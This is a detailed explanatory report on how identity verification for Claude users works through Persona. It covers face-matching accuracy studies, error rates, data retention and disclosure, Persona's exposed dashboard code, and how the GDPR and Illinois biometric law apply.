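The best-known tests of face comparison come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST measures the false non-match rate as the share of photo pairs showing the same person that score below the threshold. One of its tests compares visa application photos with pictures taken at a border. ROC (2025), a face recognition company, reports its results on that test at a threshold strict enough to allow only one false match in a million.

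A vendor's place in NIST's ranking is a rough guide at best. The face recognition software in Entrust's Onfido identity checks ranked 178th in the visa test in January 2026, up from 289th for the previous version, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*. The algorithms ranked above it may be only slightly better. NIST also tests only the comparison of photos, so its results don't cover the document check, the liveness check or any trouble the user has with the camera.

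DHS ran a test closer to the conditions of an online check. At its 2025 rally, 16 systems compared selfies with the portraits on state IDs, in a trial with 1,632 volunteers and three phone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten systems met all of DHS's minimum standards and five met its stricter goals, but three wrongly rejected more than half of the genuine users. The best systems are therefore very good, but quality varies so much that a client needs to know which one it is buying.

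In the earlier DHS demonstration, 55% of the errors arose when the software tried to extract a face from the small portrait on the ID. An honest user with a worn card or a rotated picture could fail before the software compared the portrait with the selfie.

DHS also found that the median system's false match rate was 11 times higher when it compared people with strangers from similar demographic groups than with random strangers. Only seven of the 16 systems kept the rate at an acceptable level. Shufti, one of the vendors that did well, counted 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000. That is still a low rate, but a figure based on random strangers understates the risk from an impostor who resembles the person on the ID.

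### Errors in a complete check

Honest users have to pass every step, so each added step raises their chance of being rejected. If the document test, the liveness check and the face comparison each independently rejected 3% of honest users, the complete check would reject 8.7% (1 − 0.97³).

The best public evidence on complete checks comes from a study by the US General Services Administration, the agency that buys services for the federal government, and university researchers. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues had 3,991 people try five commercial products with their own phones, in their own surroundings. The products went by made-up names, and the study counted any wrongful rejection, whichever step caused it:

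| Product | Honest users rejected |
|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% |
| Badger | 14.3% |
| Wombat | 14.6% |
| Dingo | 15.8% |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% |

Three of the five products used face comparison algorithms that NIST had tested, so NIST testing does not guarantee that a check works well for users. These rates probably overstate how many people would fail permanently, because participants never learned whether they had passed and so couldn't try again with a better picture, as Claude users can. The study also ended in April 2024, and vendors may have improved their products since. But it left out people who gave up partway through, some of them for technical reasons, which could make the rates too low.

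The study also compared demographic groups and calculated how far each group's rejection rate could differ from the product's average by chance. Dingo rejected more than 21.3% of Black participants and of participants with the darkest skin tones, which was above the chance range around its 15.8% average. Wombat rejected fewer than 9.7% of Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, which was below the chance range around its 14.6% average. Marmot's rejection rates were about equal across groups. No age group or sex stood out in the four products with the lower error rates.

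Fatima and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that some face recognition algorithms did worse for women, especially women with dark skin, and for the youngest people, while others showed no such differences, so bias depends a great deal on the product. Persona says in *Selfie recognition* that internal and outside evaluations found no material bias by age, sex or skin tone in the models it uses. It does not give error rates for each group, which would let outsiders judge what counts as "material".

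### The decision and repeated attempts

Persona's software reports whether the document and the selfie passed, and which checks failed. The business that requested the check then decides what to do, and can accept clear passes automatically and send doubtful cases to a person. Persona recommends human review when, for example, the user's country of residence does not match the country of their internet connection, which could also happen to an honest user on holiday. Persona tells people who fail that it cannot overrule the business, so a Claude user has to raise the matter with Anthropic.

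Users usually get another try first. Anthropic offers "multiple attempts" but gives no number. Two other Persona clients do give one. Indie Campers, a camper van rental company, allows up to five attempts, according to *What should I do when having trouble uploading my documents via Persona*, and GoHighLevel Assist's *KYC Verification on Persona* sets the limit at ten. Persona's *I see a "Too many attempts" message* explains that unlimited attempts would help people with fake documents, but acknowledges that a cap sometimes blocks genuine users.

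An example with invented rates shows how much the limit can matter. Suppose that 99,000 honest users and 1,000 impostors go through the check. Suppose also that each attempt wrongly rejects 2% of honest users, a much lower rate than Fatima and colleagues found, and wrongly accepts 5% of impostors. With one attempt each, the check rejects 1,980 honest users and passes 50 impostors.

If everyone who fails tries again, up to three attempts in total, and each attempt is independent, an honest user is rejected only after failing all three. The chance of that is 0.02³, or 8 in a million, so the check rejects about 1 honest user out of 99,000. An impostor needs to succeed only once, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%, so about 143 impostors pass.

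| Attempts allowed | Honest users rejected | Impostors passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,980 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | 98 |
| 3 | 1 | 143 |
| 5 | 0 | 226 |
| 10 | 0 | 401 |

On these assumptions, a second attempt is well worth allowing, because it lets 1,940 more honest users pass, along with 48 more impostors. Attempts after the third help almost no additional honest users but keep letting impostors in.

Real attempts are not independent, though. Persona's *Why does my verification keep failing?* says that repeated failures usually have the same cause. A scratched licence is still scratched on the third try, and a user who stays in the same dim room will probably take another bad picture. If half of the 1,980 honest users failed for a lasting reason, about 990 would still fail after three attempts, instead of 1. A different document or a human reviewer would help these users more than another try.

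The results of an impostor's repeated attempts are also related. Someone whose face scores far below the threshold will probably do so again, and a poor forgery will have the same flaws each time. In the extreme case, only the same 50 of the 1,000 impostors would ever pass, and they would pass every time, so extra attempts would make no difference. But impostors who learn from a failure could do better than the table shows.

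The reliability of a pass or a rejection also depends on how many of the people checked are impostors. With one attempt and 1% impostors, about two thirds of the people rejected are honest (1,980 out of 2,930). The share of impostors could be much higher if Anthropic mostly checks accounts that it already suspects. At 20%, with the same error rates, only about 8% of the people rejected would be honest, but impostors would make up about 1.3% of the people who passed, compared with 0.05% in the 1% case.

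### What a pass proves

If Anthropic asks for both the document and the selfie, a pass is good evidence that the person in front of the camera holds a genuine ID with their own face on it. The DHS results show that it is not proof, and Stobierski's *What is selfie identity verification, and how does it work?* (2022), an article on Persona's own website, calls selfie checks "not foolproof". If Anthropic asks only for the document, Persona's software marks the face comparison as "not applicable", and a pass shows only that somebody had the document at the time.

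Passing these checks doesn't show what a person intends to do with Claude. Someone planning fraud under their own name can present a valid passport and a live selfie that matches it.

It also doesn't show who uses the account afterwards, a gap that OpenAI's security keys are meant to narrow. A new selfie could show whether the same person is still using the account, and Stobierski recommends selfies as an easy way to re-verify existing users. Anthropic's help page doesn't mention repeat checks.

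## Where the ID, selfie and face template go

Anthropic is the data controller for everything a check collects, so it decides what the data is for and how long to keep it. Persona is a processor, which acts on Anthropic's instructions. Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026) refers people to its clients' privacy notices for the specifics. A Claude user therefore has to read both companies' documents to find out where a passport photo ends up.

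### The five kinds of Verification Data

In the July privacy policy, which ConductAtlas has archived, Anthropic specifies that the details it collects from an ID can include the ID number and birth date. CyberInsider noted that Anthropic does not say in the policy whether it or an outside company stores the face data. Most of the answer is on Anthropic's help page and in Persona's policy:

| Item | Main purpose | Who holds it | Who can open it | How long |
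|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID image | Testing the document | Persona | Persona, and Anthropic through Persona's platform | Anthropic decides; no published period |
| Details on the ID | Finding contradictions, confirming who the user is | Persona; Anthropic has not ruled out keeping a copy | Persona and Anthropic | Anthropic decides; no published period |
| Selfie photo or video | Liveness check and face comparison | Persona | Persona, and Anthropic through Persona's platform | Anthropic decides; no published period |
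| Face template | Comparing the two faces, detecting fraud | Persona | Persona; Anthropic has not said whether it can | Anthropic decides, up to Persona's limit of three years |
| Result | Deciding what happens to the account | Persona and Anthropic | Persona and Anthropic | No published period |

Anthropic says of the ID and selfie that "we don't copy or store those images ourselves". That statement covers only images, so Anthropic could copy a name, birth date or passport number into its own records without contradicting it. It would have a reason to, since a document number could help it recognise a banned user who comes back, but it has not said that it copies these details.

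Anthropic says it may need to open a record on Persona's platform, for example to handle an appeal, but it doesn't say which employees have access. The online game Highrise, another Persona client, tells its users that only "a very limited number" of its staff may see an ID photo and selfie, and only for compliance. In emails published by the security researcher Celeste (2026) in *the watchers, pt. 2*, Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, wrote that his staff do not decide individual cases for clients. He said this lowers the risk of a data breach from inside the company.

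Under its policy, Persona may also collect data that is not on Anthropic's list, including the phone's IP address, model and browser, an approximate location, the time a person takes over the check, and whether they copy and paste. It may also compare a person's details with records from credit bureaus, government registries, utility companies and mobile networks. The client's choice of method determines which of these apply. Anthropic already gathers similar device data from everyone who uses Claude, but a credit bureau lookup would be new. Anthropic says it asks for the minimum it needs, but users can't check that without knowing which options it has switched on.

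### Persona's subcontractors

Persona lists 20 companies that may process personal data on its behalf, three of them its own foreign subsidiaries. It marks ten as required, including Amazon's and Google's cloud services, the database companies MongoDB and Snowflake, and Cloudflare, which carries web traffic. A company on the list does not necessarily handle passport photos. Persona's privacy policy names Amazon, Google and MongoDB as examples of the cloud providers it may use for face data. Persona mainly uses data centres in the United States and Germany and encrypts any face data it stores.

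Persona's list also includes Anthropic and OpenAI, for "data extraction and analysis". Both entries depend on the services a client chooses. Persona may therefore be using Claude to read documents for some of its clients. If it did this for checks on Claude users, their ID images would pass through Anthropic's systems after all, at least briefly. Neither Persona nor Anthropic has said whether this happens. Persona says it uses no personal data to train AI models.

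### What Anthropic may use the data for

Anthropic says near the top of the help page that it uses verification data only to confirm who someone is, "and not for any other purposes". Further down, it says it also uses the data to meet its "legal and safety obligations".

Anthropic's privacy policy allows wider uses of the data. TechCrunch's *Anthropic says Claude may want to see your ID* (2026) lists them as creating and running accounts, enforcing the terms of service, investigating fraud, abuse and crime, and resolving security problems. Anthropic could therefore go well beyond confirming someone's identity and use their verified name while investigating what they did with Claude.

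The policy does support the promise about training. In its table of purposes and the data used for each, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, Anthropic lists Verification Data under fraud prevention and security, but not under model training, research or marketing.

### Promises that changed over the summer

Anthropic kept its data promises the same from 13 April to 21 June, as Diffchecker's comparison of the help page shows. By late August it had rewritten several of them, and the new wording was still there in November:

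| Subject | April to June | Late August onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Companies bound by the limits on use | Persona, by name | "Our fraud prevention partners" |
| What they may use the data for | Verification, and improving Persona's ability to prevent fraud | Verification and fraud prevention |
| Deletion | Persona must delete the data within limits that Anthropic sets | No sentence on deletion |
| Instructions | Persona processes the data under Anthropic's instructions | Sentence removed |
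| Who shares the data | The user, Persona and Anthropic | The user, Anthropic and the fraud prevention partners |

The most important sentence Anthropic removed was about deletion. In April, it told users that Persona was "bound" to delete their data within set limits, though it never published those limits. In August, Anthropic still said that it decides how long to keep the data, so the deletion rules may well be the same, but users no longer have a public promise to hold the company to.

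The change to the permitted uses is harder to judge. In the spring, Persona could use a Claude user's data to get better at catching fraud in general, which would also benefit its other clients. The phrase "fraud prevention" may cover only fraud against Anthropic, or it may allow the same uses as before.

The plural "partners" may allow companies other than Persona to receive verification data. Anthropic's list of subcontractors, as ConductAtlas (2026) captured it in July, had four under fraud and abuse detection: Persona, Yoti, Sift and Arkose Labs. Read literally, the new wording would cover all four, though Anthropic may have chosen the plural just to cover Yoti, which runs its age checks. Anthropic still names Persona as the company that collects and holds the ID and selfie.

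### How long the data stays

Anthropic has published no retention period for any of the five items. Its *How long do you store my data?* doesn't mention IDs or selfies, which leaves only the general rule that Anthropic keeps personal data as long as "reasonably necessary". The same document does give periods for other data. Anthropic removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, and keeps chats that its systems flag as violations for up to two years, feedback for five years, and the safety scores attached to flagged chats for up to seven years. TechCrunch asked in June when the company deleted the documents, and a spokesperson did not immediately say.

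Persona's policy says it destroys face templates when the check is complete or within three years of the person's "last interaction with Persona", depending on the client's instructions, unless the law requires it to keep them longer. It doesn't explain whether a check for a different client counts as an interaction and restarts the three years. For ID images and document details, the policy mentions only the client's instructions, but Song told Celeste that three years is the most Persona allows any client.

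Persona also deletes everything by default as soon as a check is finished, but this default appears only in the age assurance part of its policy, so users can't assume that it applies to identity verification.

Other services that have used Persona have been more specific:

| Service | What the period covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Roblox, according to TechCrunch | Users' images | Deleted immediately after processing |
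| Discord's test in early 2026 | Information submitted for an age check | Up to 7 days |
| Highrise | Biometric data | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, according to Celeste | Data from identity checks | Up to 1 year |
| Claude | Verification Data | Not published |

Immediate deletion suits an age check, because the client needs only the answer. Anthropic has a reason to keep identity records for longer, because its staff could not check a disputed result against the original photo if Persona had already deleted it. That could justify keeping the images until the deadline for an appeal has passed, but it does not explain why Anthropic won't publish the retention period.

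How long Persona keeps each record largely determines how much a thief could take. If Persona checked 1,000 Claude users a week and deleted each record after seven days, it would hold about 1,000 records at any time. It would hold about 4,300 if it kept each record for 30 days, 52,000 for one year and 156,000 for three years.

### Disclosure to governments and others

On its help page, Anthropic promises to keep identity data within the arrangement "except where legally required to respond to valid legal processes", which would usually mean a warrant or subpoena.

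Anthropic allows itself more in the privacy policy. Since 8 July, according to the text in ConductAtlas, it may share personal data with governments, police or other third parties if it has "a good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary" to:

1. comply with a law, legal process or an enforceable government request;
2. prevent serious harm to a person or to property;
3. detect or deal with fraud or other illegal activity; or
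4. enforce its terms, or protect the rights, property or safety of Anthropic, its users or others.

Only the first of these involves a legal demand. In the other three cases, Anthropic could choose to hand over a user's name and passport details, which the help page seems to rule out. The help page refers readers to the policy for full details, so it is safer to assume that the policy's broader text applies.

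Anthropic already had discretion to disclose personal data before it added the good-faith wording. Under the clause in force until July, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Disclosure to Authorities and Legal Compliance*, Anthropic could give personal data to third parties if it determined this was necessary to protect somebody's safety, prevent fraud or enforce its contracts. It could also give data to regulators in response to their requests or "to assist in investigations". The new clause is slightly stricter about government requests, which now have to be enforceable to count under the first heading. It is looser in other ways, since it names law enforcement and requires only an honest belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary. Google uses almost the same wording for YouTube Kids.

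Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* described the changes on third-party sharing as added "clarity". That is a fair description of the wording, but the old clause dates from a policy that had no category for ID and face data, and the same discretion matters more when it extends to passports. PPC Land reported that the US Justice Department had argued in February 2026 that attorney-client privilege does not protect conversations with Claude, partly because Anthropic might disclose them to the government. A verified ID would also give investigators much better evidence of who used the account.

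US authorities can also go directly to Persona, as TechCrunch pointed out. Persona says in a notice for Illinois residents that it may disclose face data if a law, warrant or subpoena requires it. Celeste asked Song whether police could get the data of people a client had screened and turned away, and under what legal process. Song did not answer that in the published emails.

### The code that Persona left exposed

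On 16 February 2026, Celeste and two other researchers reported that Persona had left 2,456 readable source files for its client dashboard at a public web address. According to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, the files showed that Persona's software can run 269 different checks, including facial recognition against watchlists. The code also had functions for sending reports to the American and Canadian agencies that deal with money laundering.

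In *Post-incident review*, Persona's director of security, Harris (2026), explained that an engineer had set up a test site on 4 February and allowed source maps, which are files that turn a website's compressed code back into code a programmer can easily read. Persona's security team learned of the researchers' post at 5:10 pm on 16 February and took the site down 24 minutes later. Harris wrote that the domain had never held customer data, and that anyone who visits Persona's dashboard downloads the same code in compressed form.

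The researchers had found code and did not report finding anyone's ID or selfie. The Next Web later wrote that "Persona data" had turned up on a US government-authorised endpoint, which could easily mislead readers. Persona also disputed that the endpoint was government-authorised. Song told Celeste that the site was a new system under development, separate from the one assessors had examined for FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. Celeste agreed that this made the lapse less serious, but could not confirm Song's account from outside.

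Persona had been careless. Harris acknowledged that the company had no clear policy on source maps outside its live systems and no automatic scan to detect them. Persona has since banned them from all public sites and said it was setting up filters to block them. The failure was modest compared with a leak of passports, but clients choose Persona partly for its security.

Each client chooses which of the 269 checks to use. Song said the code includes functions that many clients cannot use, so the total doesn't show how many checks a Claude user goes through. He said a face is compared with watchlist pictures only if the client has turned the feature on, the person has consented, and the person's other details already match an entry.

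The researchers found from public records of security certificates that Persona had run a dedicated watchlist service for OpenAI since November 2023, about 18 months before OpenAI told users about any identity requirement. Song said that this service compared only names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions lists, and stored nothing. He also wrote that more than 99% of matches across Persona's watchlist products are false alarms. Anthropic has not said whether it orders the same screening for Claude users. If it does, nearly everyone flagged would be wrongly matched at that rate.

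By Celeste's count, Song fully answered six of the researchers' 18 questions and partly answered three. The questions he left open included whether Persona had assessed its compliance with Illinois's biometric data law, and what makes its software label a face as "suspicious". His answers about OpenAI came with a signed statement, but outsiders cannot test most of them.

### Discord's test and Peter Thiel's investment

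Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, reported that the chat platform Discord had tried Persona's age checks on a small number of users. Both companies said the arrangement lasted less than a month and ended before the researchers found the exposed files. If their account is right, the exposure can't have been the original reason for the split.

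Users got conflicting information about their data during the test. Discord said publicly that face scans never left a person's device. But it told some British users, in a help page it later deleted, that Persona might store their information for up to seven days. Song then said that Persona had deleted everything as soon as each check was done. He may be right, but participants could not have known that from what Discord had told them.

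Peter Thiel's stake in Persona comes through Founders Fund, a venture capital firm he co-founded that has also invested in Anthropic. Palantir is a separate company. Song has acknowledged the money from Founders Fund, but says Persona does not work with Palantir or interact with Thiel. He also said in February that Persona had no federal agency clients, although it was competing for contracts to verify government employees who work remotely.

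An investor may have some influence over a company, but owning shares does not give the investor access to the personal data the company holds. Celeste, who was otherwise quite critical of Persona, made the same point about Palantir. Anthropic has a more direct connection with Palantir, whose government cloud is on the list of subcontractors that ConductAtlas captured. That entry applies only to Claude for Government, so it is not evidence that consumers' IDs go there.

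### The Discord breach and the case for outside custody

Anthropic says it protects users partly by keeping their verification data outside its own systems. The best argument for this is that Anthropic holds people's conversations while Persona holds copies of their passports, so an intruder at one company does not automatically get both.

The separation is incomplete, however, because Anthropic's staff can open records on Persona's platform. An intruder who took over the login of an employee with access might be able to open them too. The damage would depend on how many employees have access and how many records each can open.

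Discord's breach of October 2025 shows the risk of leaving IDs with an outside company. Hackers got more than 70,000 users' government IDs from 5CA, a Discord contractor. Persona was not involved. According to Gioino, Discord stressed that its own systems had not been breached and said the incident affected only people who had contacted its customer support or its trust and safety team. Hackers also got some of these people's IP addresses and limited billing data.

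The 5CA case is especially relevant to appeals because Anthropic uses several outside companies for user support, including Intercom, Nutun and Boldr. Anthropic tells users who can't complete a check to contact it through a form. Someone who attaches a photo of their passport to a support message might be putting it in a system that Persona doesn't run. In its promise about where it keeps IDs, Anthropic describes the verification process but doesn't mention support messages. Persona asks people not to include copies of their ID when they contact it.

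Having an outside company hold the data also concentrates it. Persona has run checks for OpenAI, Roblox and LinkedIn as well as Anthropic, which makes it a more attractive target than any one client's store of IDs. A specialist may well protect the data better than an AI company would, and Song argues that Persona has every reason to delete it because "the liability is too great". Prompt deletion, which Anthropic can order, would leave less for hackers to steal whichever company held the data.

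Tanya Chib, a technology lawyer quoted by PPC Land, warned that most users would not notice that a company they had never heard of was processing their biometric data under terms they had not separately reviewed. Under those terms, US residents waive the right to bring or join a class action against Persona. The waiver also covers disputes with Persona's clients if Persona could be liable, so it might apply to a claim against Anthropic over a leaked passport.

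## The law on face data, and checks that need less of it

Anthropic gives "legal obligations" as one reason for its ID checks, but it has never said which ones. Data protection law is more lenient when a company must collect data than when it chooses to, so which obligations apply affects how easily Anthropic can justify holding passports and face templates.

### Whether a law required the checks

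In April 2026, no American, British or EU law appears to have required a general chatbot to establish its users' legal names. The laws that came closest were about age, sanctions and exports.

Age laws are the easiest to confuse with laws that require identity checks. According to *Online Age Assurance and Identity Checks*, the UK and Australia already required Discord to verify ages when it extended its checks worldwide in early 2026, expecting other countries to follow. These laws require platforms to check a user's age, not their name, and Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s prohibits platforms from making government ID the only option. In April, Anthropic listed use by under-18s among its reasons for bans, but ID Tech Wire noted that the company did not describe the ID check as an age gate.

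US sanctions forbid American companies from dealing with listed people and with certain territories. They don't prescribe how companies must comply, so a company can block internet addresses, check where a payment card was issued, or compare names with the lists. A passport gives it a more reliable name to compare. So Anthropic could truthfully say that the ID check helps it obey the law, even if the law didn't require one.

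The June export order on Anthropic's strongest models, which came two months after the checks began, came closer than any other rule to requiring proof of nationality. Techzine reported that Anthropic withdrew both models because it had no immediate way to verify users' identities. This suggests that the company had not built the April check to prove nationality.

Anthropic therefore seems to have chosen the checks, perhaps partly to comply with laws it could have satisfied in other ways. That choice weakens one of its legal arguments in Europe, where a company may process personal data to meet a "legal obligation". Anthropic lists this among its grounds for using Verification Data, but the obligation has to come from the law of the EU or a member state, so American sanctions and export rules do not count.

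### Consent to a face template in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include health records, religious beliefs and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. A photograph becomes biometric data only when software processes it in a way that can confirm who the person is, as Persona's does when it computes a face template. Anthropic writes in its privacy policy that the templates "may be considered 'biometric data' in some jurisdictions" but, as PPC Land pointed out, does not specify which.

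The distinction matters because a company can often justify using a name or passport number by its "legitimate interests", such as preventing fraud, if these outweigh the harm to the person. That justification is not enough for special categories of data. For a commercial check like Anthropic's, the most realistic justification is the person's explicit consent. According to the policy text in ConductAtlas, Anthropic relies on consent "where you choose to verify your identity using biometric data".

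Consent is valid under the GDPR only if the person can refuse or withdraw it without suffering for it. Tanya Chib, the lawyer quoted by PPC Land, objected that Anthropic presents the check as a choice without telling users what happens if they decline. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, adopted guidelines on video cameras in 2020. They say that companies that rely on consent to use face recognition for entry to a building must offer another way in at no extra cost. In a 2023 case about Facebook's owner, Meta, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that users must be free to refuse data processing that the service does not need without giving up the service altogether.

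Someone applying to Anthropic's cybersecurity programme can refuse the ID check and keep the Claude access they already had, so their choice is fairly free. A flagged user's choice is harder to call free because, if the spokesperson's explanation in SC Media is right, they may lose their account by refusing.

Anthropic could answer that the flag puts the account at risk, not the user's refusal. It may close accounts that break its rules, and on this view the check only gives the user an extra way to keep one. This argument is reasonable where Anthropic already has enough evidence for a ban. It is weaker where the company would have left the account alone if it had not asked the user for a face scan, because then the refusal is what puts the account at risk.

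Anthropic could avoid much of the problem by letting a trained employee compare the selfie with the passport photo by eye. No software would compute a template, so the special rules on biometric data would not apply. The employee might be slower and would also make mistakes, but users would have an alternative to automated face matching. Anthropic does not offer one on its help page.

Users can also withdraw consent. Anthropic recognises this right in its policy, but the example it gives is disconnecting a health app. Anthropic doesn't explain whether someone who has passed an ID check can have their face template deleted and keep their account.

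PPC Land also questioned why Anthropic lists "vital interests", a ground usually reserved for matters of life and death, alongside consent. This may be because Anthropic's table groups several purposes in one row, including protecting "your safety or that of any other person", which it added in July. Vital interests would fit a life-threatening emergency, but probably have little to do with routine ID checks.

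### Necessity, storage and automated decisions

The GDPR limits companies to the data they need for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. A company that could achieve the same result with much less data will find it harder to argue that the extra data is necessary, though the law doesn't require companies to adopt every new privacy technology.

Companies must also delete personal data once they no longer need it, and tell people either how long they will keep it or how they will decide. Anthropic, which has published no retention period for Verification Data, relies on a general promise to keep data as long as "reasonably necessary". EU regulators rejected that kind of wording in their transparency guidelines, writing that a company cannot just say it will keep data as long as its legitimate purposes require.

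The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Anthropic says in its policy that it makes no such decisions. Whether this is true of the ID checks depends on two things Anthropic has not explained.

One legal question is how much a person at Anthropic does before an account closes. Persona's clients can act on its results automatically. If software rejects the selfie and Anthropic's system then disables the account, an employee who reviews the case only after an appeal took no part in the original decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

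The other is how serious the loss of a Claude account is. Someone who used the free plan for recipes can easily go elsewhere. A freelance programmer who loses their main tool and their work in progress has a much better case that the effect is serious. If the effect is serious, the GDPR generally gives the person the right to have a human review the decision and to contest it, and allows automated decisions based on biometric data only in narrow circumstances, such as with explicit consent.

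PPC Land identified Anthropic Ireland, in Dublin, as the data controller for European users, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission would probably lead any investigation. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on consent or special categories of data is the higher of €20 million and 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois has the American biometric law that companies fear most, because individuals can sue under it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers scans of face geometry but excludes photographs. It therefore doesn't cover a picture of a driver's licence, but very probably covers a face template made from that picture.

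Before collecting a template, a company must:

- tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing biometric data;
- tell them in writing the specific purpose, and how long it will keep and use the data; and
- get a written release, for which an electronic signature is enough.

A company that holds such data must also publish a retention schedule and rules for permanently destroying the data. It must destroy a template once the original purpose for collecting it is satisfied, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.

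Persona's upper limit for face templates is also three years from the last interaction. That is the longest the act allows, but the act can require deletion sooner. If the purpose of collecting a template was a single identity check, the company arguably has to delete it when the check ends. If the company also told the user that it would keep the template to recognise repeat fraud, it could argue that the purpose continues. A court might therefore have to decide how broadly a company can define its purpose.

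Anthropic might argue that these duties fall on Persona, which holds the templates and has published the longest time it will keep them. A claimant would reply that Anthropic orders the checks, sets the retention rules and can open verification records. If a court agreed that Anthropic also possessed or collected the data, Anthropic's lack of a published retention period would be a problem. Persona may give Illinois users more detail on its consent screen, which would help both companies.

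The act exempts financial institutions that are covered by the main federal law on financial privacy. So a bank can run much the same check on an Illinois customer without risking a claim under the act, but an AI company has no such exemption.

### The possible damages

A person who wins in court can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if these are greater. They can also recover legal costs.

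In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim arose each time a company collected or transmitted a person's biometric data, so these sums could multiply quickly. The state legislature changed the rule in August 2024, and repeatedly collecting the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now counts as one violation, with at most one recovery. It set a separate limit for repeatedly disclosing the data to the same recipient, so a claimant might still argue for one recovery for collection and another for disclosure.

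Suppose that 10,000 people in Illinois take selfies for a check that breaks the act, and each needs three attempts:

| How the court counts | Negligent ($1,000) | Intentional or reckless ($5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One recovery per person | $10 million | $50 million |
| One for collection and one for disclosure | $20 million | $100 million |
| One for every attempt, as before August 2024 | $30 million | $150 million |

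The top row is the usual reading of the amended act, but it is a maximum because judges may award less or nothing. A federal appeals court confirmed this discretion on 1 April 2026 in *Clay v. Union Pacific*, according to a law firm's briefing, Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). The court's main ruling was that the amendment covers cases already pending when it passed. That does not affect Claude users, because Anthropic introduced its checks long after the amendment passed.

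Ten thousand is also a high figure, since Anthropic says these checks are rare. Illinois has just under 4% of the US population, so if users are spread evenly, 10,000 checks there would mean about 270,000 nationwide. If Anthropic had checked 20,000 people, all in the US, about 740 would be in Illinois. The maximum would then be roughly $740,000 for negligence or $3.7 million for intentional or reckless violations.

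Settlements tend to be smaller than the statutory maximum. Biometric Update's *Veriff settles BIPA claim for $4M, defendants reaching for victory strategies* reported that Veriff, another ID-checking company, agreed to pay $4 million without admitting wrongdoing. Class members were to get $300 to $600 each. At that rate, paying 10,000 people would cost $3 million to $6 million.

### Lawsuits over similar checks

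By early December 2026, no lawsuit or regulator's inquiry over Claude's ID checks appears to have been publicly reported. The checks had been running for less than eight months, and users who pass without trouble have little reason to consult a lawyer.

Biometric Update's *Illinois biometric data privacy lawsuit merry go round keeps spinning* reported that Walmart, another Persona client, settled allegations that it had collected delivery drivers' face data without informed consent. Walmart's Spark app for drivers had adopted Persona's selfie checks in 2023. The settlement shows that a company can be sued even if it hires a specialist to run its checks, though it doesn't establish that the checks were illegal.

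The closest chatbot case concerns Grok, made by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026) reported in October that an Illinois resident accused the company of collecting and keeping faceprints without written consent. According to Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans*, the proposed class action concerns photos that people uploaded for Grok to edit. The claimant may have to prove that Grok makes face templates at all. That would be easier to prove against Anthropic, whose privacy policy lists face templates, so the dispute would mostly be about notice and consent.

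Under Persona's terms, US users waive class actions, which could split a large claim into many small ones. Users may still be able to go to court, however. Biometric Update described a dispute in which users of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase took their biometric claims to private arbitration. The users say they paid their fees but Coinbase refused to pay its own, after which the arbitration closed and they were free to go to court.

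### An age check without a name

Anthropic tells users that it asks for "the minimum information required to verify your identity". Even that may be more than it needs, because verifying an identity is not always necessary. If Anthropic only needs to know whether someone is an adult, a yes or no is enough.

Anthropic's age check through Yoti works that way. Anthropic says on its age assurance page that it stores no personal data from the check. That is slightly too strong, since a pass or fail attached to an account is personal data, and Anthropic includes such results in its definition of Verification Data. But a leak of that record would reveal very little.

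Yoti's three methods protect privacy to different degrees. A face estimate needs no document, but it is least useful for people close to the age limit, because software can easily mistake a 19-year-old for a 17-year-old. Photographing an ID is more reliable, but Yoti briefly handles the whole document. The "over 18" confirmation from Yoti's app discloses the least at the time of the check, but the user must already have verified their age with the app.

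Companies that check ages normally delete the evidence afterwards. According to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Juggle Verifying Kids' Ages With Privacy Restrictions*, some US states require them to delete the data once they have verified an age. Age checks can still conflict with federal law, which requires a parent's consent before a company collects data from a child under 13, because a company may have to collect data to find out that somebody is under 13. Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, wanted an exception for data that a company uses only to verify age and then promptly deletes.

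### Disclosing one fact from a mobile licence

Some governments issue driving licences to phones. A mobile licence is more than a picture of a card. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 18013-5, it is a set of separate facts, such as a name, a birth date and "over 18: yes", which the issuing authority has protected with a digital signature. The holder can disclose one fact and withhold the others:

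1. The authority adds a long random number to each fact and runs the two through a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a short code. Changing the data even slightly produces a completely different code.
2. It puts all the codes in a list, signs the list and sends everything to the phone.
3. When a website asks whether the holder is over 18, the phone asks the holder for permission. It then sends the signed list, the fact "over 18: yes" and the random number that belongs to that fact.
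4. The website recalculates the code and looks for it in the list. If the code is there and the signature is genuine, the authority really did certify that fact.
5. The phone also signs the exchange with a secret key that it keeps in protected hardware, which shows that nobody has merely copied the licence to another device.

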